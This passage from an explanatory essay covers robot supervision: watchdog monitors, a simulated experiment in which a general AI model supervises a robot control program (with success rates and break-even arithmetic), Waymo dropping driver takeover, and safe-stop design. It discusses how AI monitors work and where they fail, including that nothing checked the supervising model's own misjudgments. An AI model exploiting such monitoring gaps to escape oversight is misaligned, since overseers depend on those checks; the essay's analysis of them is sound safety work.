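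The chain of monitors can end without a person watching the last one. Engineers can require the last monitor to send a signal every second and make the robot stop if the signal doesn't arrive. If the monitor stops working, the failure is then obvious, as Bainbridge wanted. A monitor can also keep sending its signal while its assessments are wrong, so the company has to test it on planted faults too, as it tests Omar. Somebody must check the results every week, but people are much better at this than at catching a fault within seconds.

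### An AI model in charge of a robot

Monitors have usually been simpler than the machines they watch. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with a monitor more complex than the machine it watched. In this arrangement, called RoboHarness-Zero, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model, supervised Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a learned control program that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. No person was involved, and the robot and its kitchen were simulated.

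The control program often moved the robot well but did the wrong thing. In a sample of its earlier failures, an estimated 43% involved choosing the wrong object or losing track of the task. When asked to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stir, it put in one and began stirring. These failures were silent because the program continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

The supervision works like this:

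1. The control program gets the whole instruction and starts work.
2. By default, after every eight seconds of movement, the AI model looks at the camera pictures and judges whether the robot has made progress on the current step.
3. If it has, the model leaves the robot alone.
4. If the robot has stalled or gone for the wrong object, the model rewords the instruction, for example by naming "the green-handled peeler".
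5. If the robot has physically failed twice on the same step, or has done something worse such as dropping an object, the model may move the robot itself for a limited time and then hand control back.

The researchers ran each of 200 scenes with and without the supervisor, and also with a much cruder arrangement that only repeated the original instruction every eight seconds.

| | Scenes the robot completed alone (115) | Scenes it failed alone (85) | Total completed |
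|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI supervisor | 104 | 37 | 141 |
| With the instruction repeated | 96 | 17 | 113 |

The supervisor raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 6.5 to 19.5 percentage points. In 23 of the 37 rescues, Shen and colleagues could trace a stall, an intervention and then success at the same step. In another ten, the supervisor only monitored the robot, so it did not cause those rescues. Repeating the instruction completed nine of the same ten scenes.

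It is also unclear how many failures the supervisor caused. The robot failed 11 scenes that it had completed alone. The supervisor intervened in all 11 and moved the robot itself in nine. In three scenes, its corrective grasp missed and a software flaw then kept the gripper shut. In another, it seems to have raised a false alarm, telling the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. But all 11 scenes also failed when the software just repeated the instruction, so the robot may have completed some of them alone only by luck.

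The main difficulty came after the supervisor noticed trouble. It intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes where the robot failed both with and without it, and the failure usually came in a later step, such as a second grasp or the return of control. In a separate set of runs with a different supervising model, only 11 of 35 failed attempts ended in recovery after an intervention. Shen and colleagues cite a similar finding by Soddy and colleagues, who could predict a control program's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably prevented them. Human operators, too, can notice a fault and be unable to correct it. Wrong choices of object, the failures most like a robot in the wrong lane, were also among the harder ones to rescue, with 6 of 20 ending in recovery.

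### What a kitchen simulation can't show

A delivery robot that completed only 57.5% of its trips would not be in service, and supervision gets harder to justify as a robot improves. A supervisor that sometimes spoils good work has more good work to spoil and fewer failures to rescue. With b for the robot's own success rate, Shen and colleagues show that supervision breaks even when:

share of successes kept = 1 − rescue rate × (1 − b) ÷ b

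At the observed rescue rate of 43.5%, a supervisor needs to keep only about 68% of the successes of a robot that succeeds 57.5% of the time to avoid lowering its success rate. This supervisor kept 90.4%. For a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, it would need to keep nearly 98%, and keeping 90.4% would lower the success rate to about 88%. The supervisor might do less damage to a more reliable robot, since it kept 96.6% of successes on simple tasks. Even that would leave the better robot's success rate at about 94%, slightly lower than with no supervisor.

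Delays and mistakes also mattered less in the simulation than they would on a street. The software ended each scene as soon as the task was complete, so the supervisor could never spoil a finished job by carrying on. Each scene involved an average of 71 requests to the AI model, and waiting for the answers took up 87% of the running time. The checks took place between spells of movement, so a simulated pan would not boil over while the robot waited for its next instruction, as a real one would. The longest scene contained less than four minutes of movement, and a failed task hurt nobody.

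The researchers had developed the system on 47 of the 50 kinds of task they tested it on. Ten of the test scenes also matched scenes from development, but leaving them out barely changed the gain. The researchers then tried four other control programs on 50 scenes each. All four improved by eight to ten percentage points and between them lost only one of 59 successes, which suggests that the supervisor doesn't have to be rebuilt for every robot. The researchers did not run any of these tests on a physical machine.

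The experiment shows that an AI model can detect some silent failures without anyone having listed them beforehand, which ordinary alarms can't do. But something still has to monitor the model. GPT-6 Astra relied on the same cameras as the control program, and nothing in the setup could detect when the model misjudged a scene. If a company supervised its whole fleet through one AI service, a fault in that service would also affect every robot at once.

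### Google takes the driver out

The other strategy is to build robots that don't need a person to step in. Google adopted it early, after trying cars that relied on a person to take over. In 2012 and 2013 it lent prototypes to employees from outside the project, who could let the car drive itself on the motorway part of their commute. They had agreed to watch the road at all times, and cameras in the cars recorded what they did. One turned round to search the back seat at about 65 mph. John Krafcik, who later led the project as Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or played with their phones and that one had fallen asleep. The company dropped the feature and set out to build a car that would never need its passenger to drive.

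The company didn't publish how many people stopped watching, so this evidence is anecdotal. But the conditions favoured watching, since these were employees who knew the car was a prototype and had promised to supervise it. When a feature is sold to millions of people, some will fall asleep while using it, and the Tempe crash showed that paying someone to watch doesn't solve the problem.

Waymo's decision not to rely on a driver to take over made its system harder to build. A carmaker that can call on the driver can sell a system that handles most of a motorway journey, but a car with no driver has to handle everything or stop safely. Waymo did not open rides without anyone at the wheel to the general public until 2020. Its cars no longer need a person to save them within seconds, but they still request advice from remote agents.

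### Stopping safely

A robot without a rescuer needs a minimal risk condition that it can reach by itself. It has to recognise that it can't continue, choose somewhere to stop, get there with whatever still works, and tell somebody. Getting there can be the hard part. A lorry at 55 mph that takes 15 seconds to slow down and pull onto the hard shoulder travels about 185 metres, and it needs brakes, steering and a view of the road throughout, even though something has just failed. Designers therefore have to fit backup systems that the same fault can't disable, and these cost money every day on every vehicle, including those that never need them.

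Simply cutting the power can be more dangerous than the fault:

| Robot | Danger of stopping at once | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot on a pedestrian crossing | Traffic hits it or swerves round it | Finish crossing, then stop |
| Car in a motorway lane | Another vehicle runs into it | Reach the shoulder or an exit |
| Robotaxi at a junction | It blocks a fire engine | Clear the junction first |
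| Flying drone | It falls | Land under control |
| Walking robot | It topples onto someone | Lower itself to the ground |
| Surgical robot in the middle of a cut | The patient keeps bleeding | Hold still or withdraw so that a surgeon can finish |

For most of these robots, better engineering can replace the person who steps in. But when a surgical robot stops, somebody still has to close the wound, and a surgeon who always operates with the robot may have little practice at doing that without it. The hospital has to keep that surgeon in practice or have another surgeon nearby who is, because making the robot stop more safely doesn't avoid Bainbridge's problem.

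A robot that stops whenever it is uncertain also creates work for other people. If designers make it stop at the slightest uncertainty, it will be in the way more often, and the mass stoppage in San Francisco showed what can happen when the same uncertainty stops many robots at once. Designers can make it tolerate more uncertainty, but then it will sometimes continue when it shouldn't. The right threshold depends on the place, since frequent stops are acceptable for a delivery robot on a wide pavement but not on a tram line.

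### Faults that never trigger a stop

None of this helps with a fault that the robot doesn't detect. The Waymo cars that drove past school buses could have pulled over, but their software didn't detect a problem. Likewise, a robot whose position estimate is off by two metres can stop in a cycle lane when its software has it at a safe stopping place.

A person or system outside the robot has to find such faults, but not necessarily in time to prevent each one. A company can review recordings afterwards and correct the software. Suppose a fleet breaks a traffic rule about school buses 20 times a week without detecting it, and staff review a random 1% of all driving. On average, they will find one violation in five weeks, after about 100 have happened. If they instead review every recording that contains a school bus, they could find the problem within days.

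That is a poor defence if a single violation can kill a child, so the vehicle still needs good onboard monitors. For less dangerous faults, review is a much more reasonable use of people than live supervision, since a reviewer can pause, go back and ask a colleague. Targeted searches find only the faults somebody thought to look for, so the company would also need to keep the random sample, even though it is slow.
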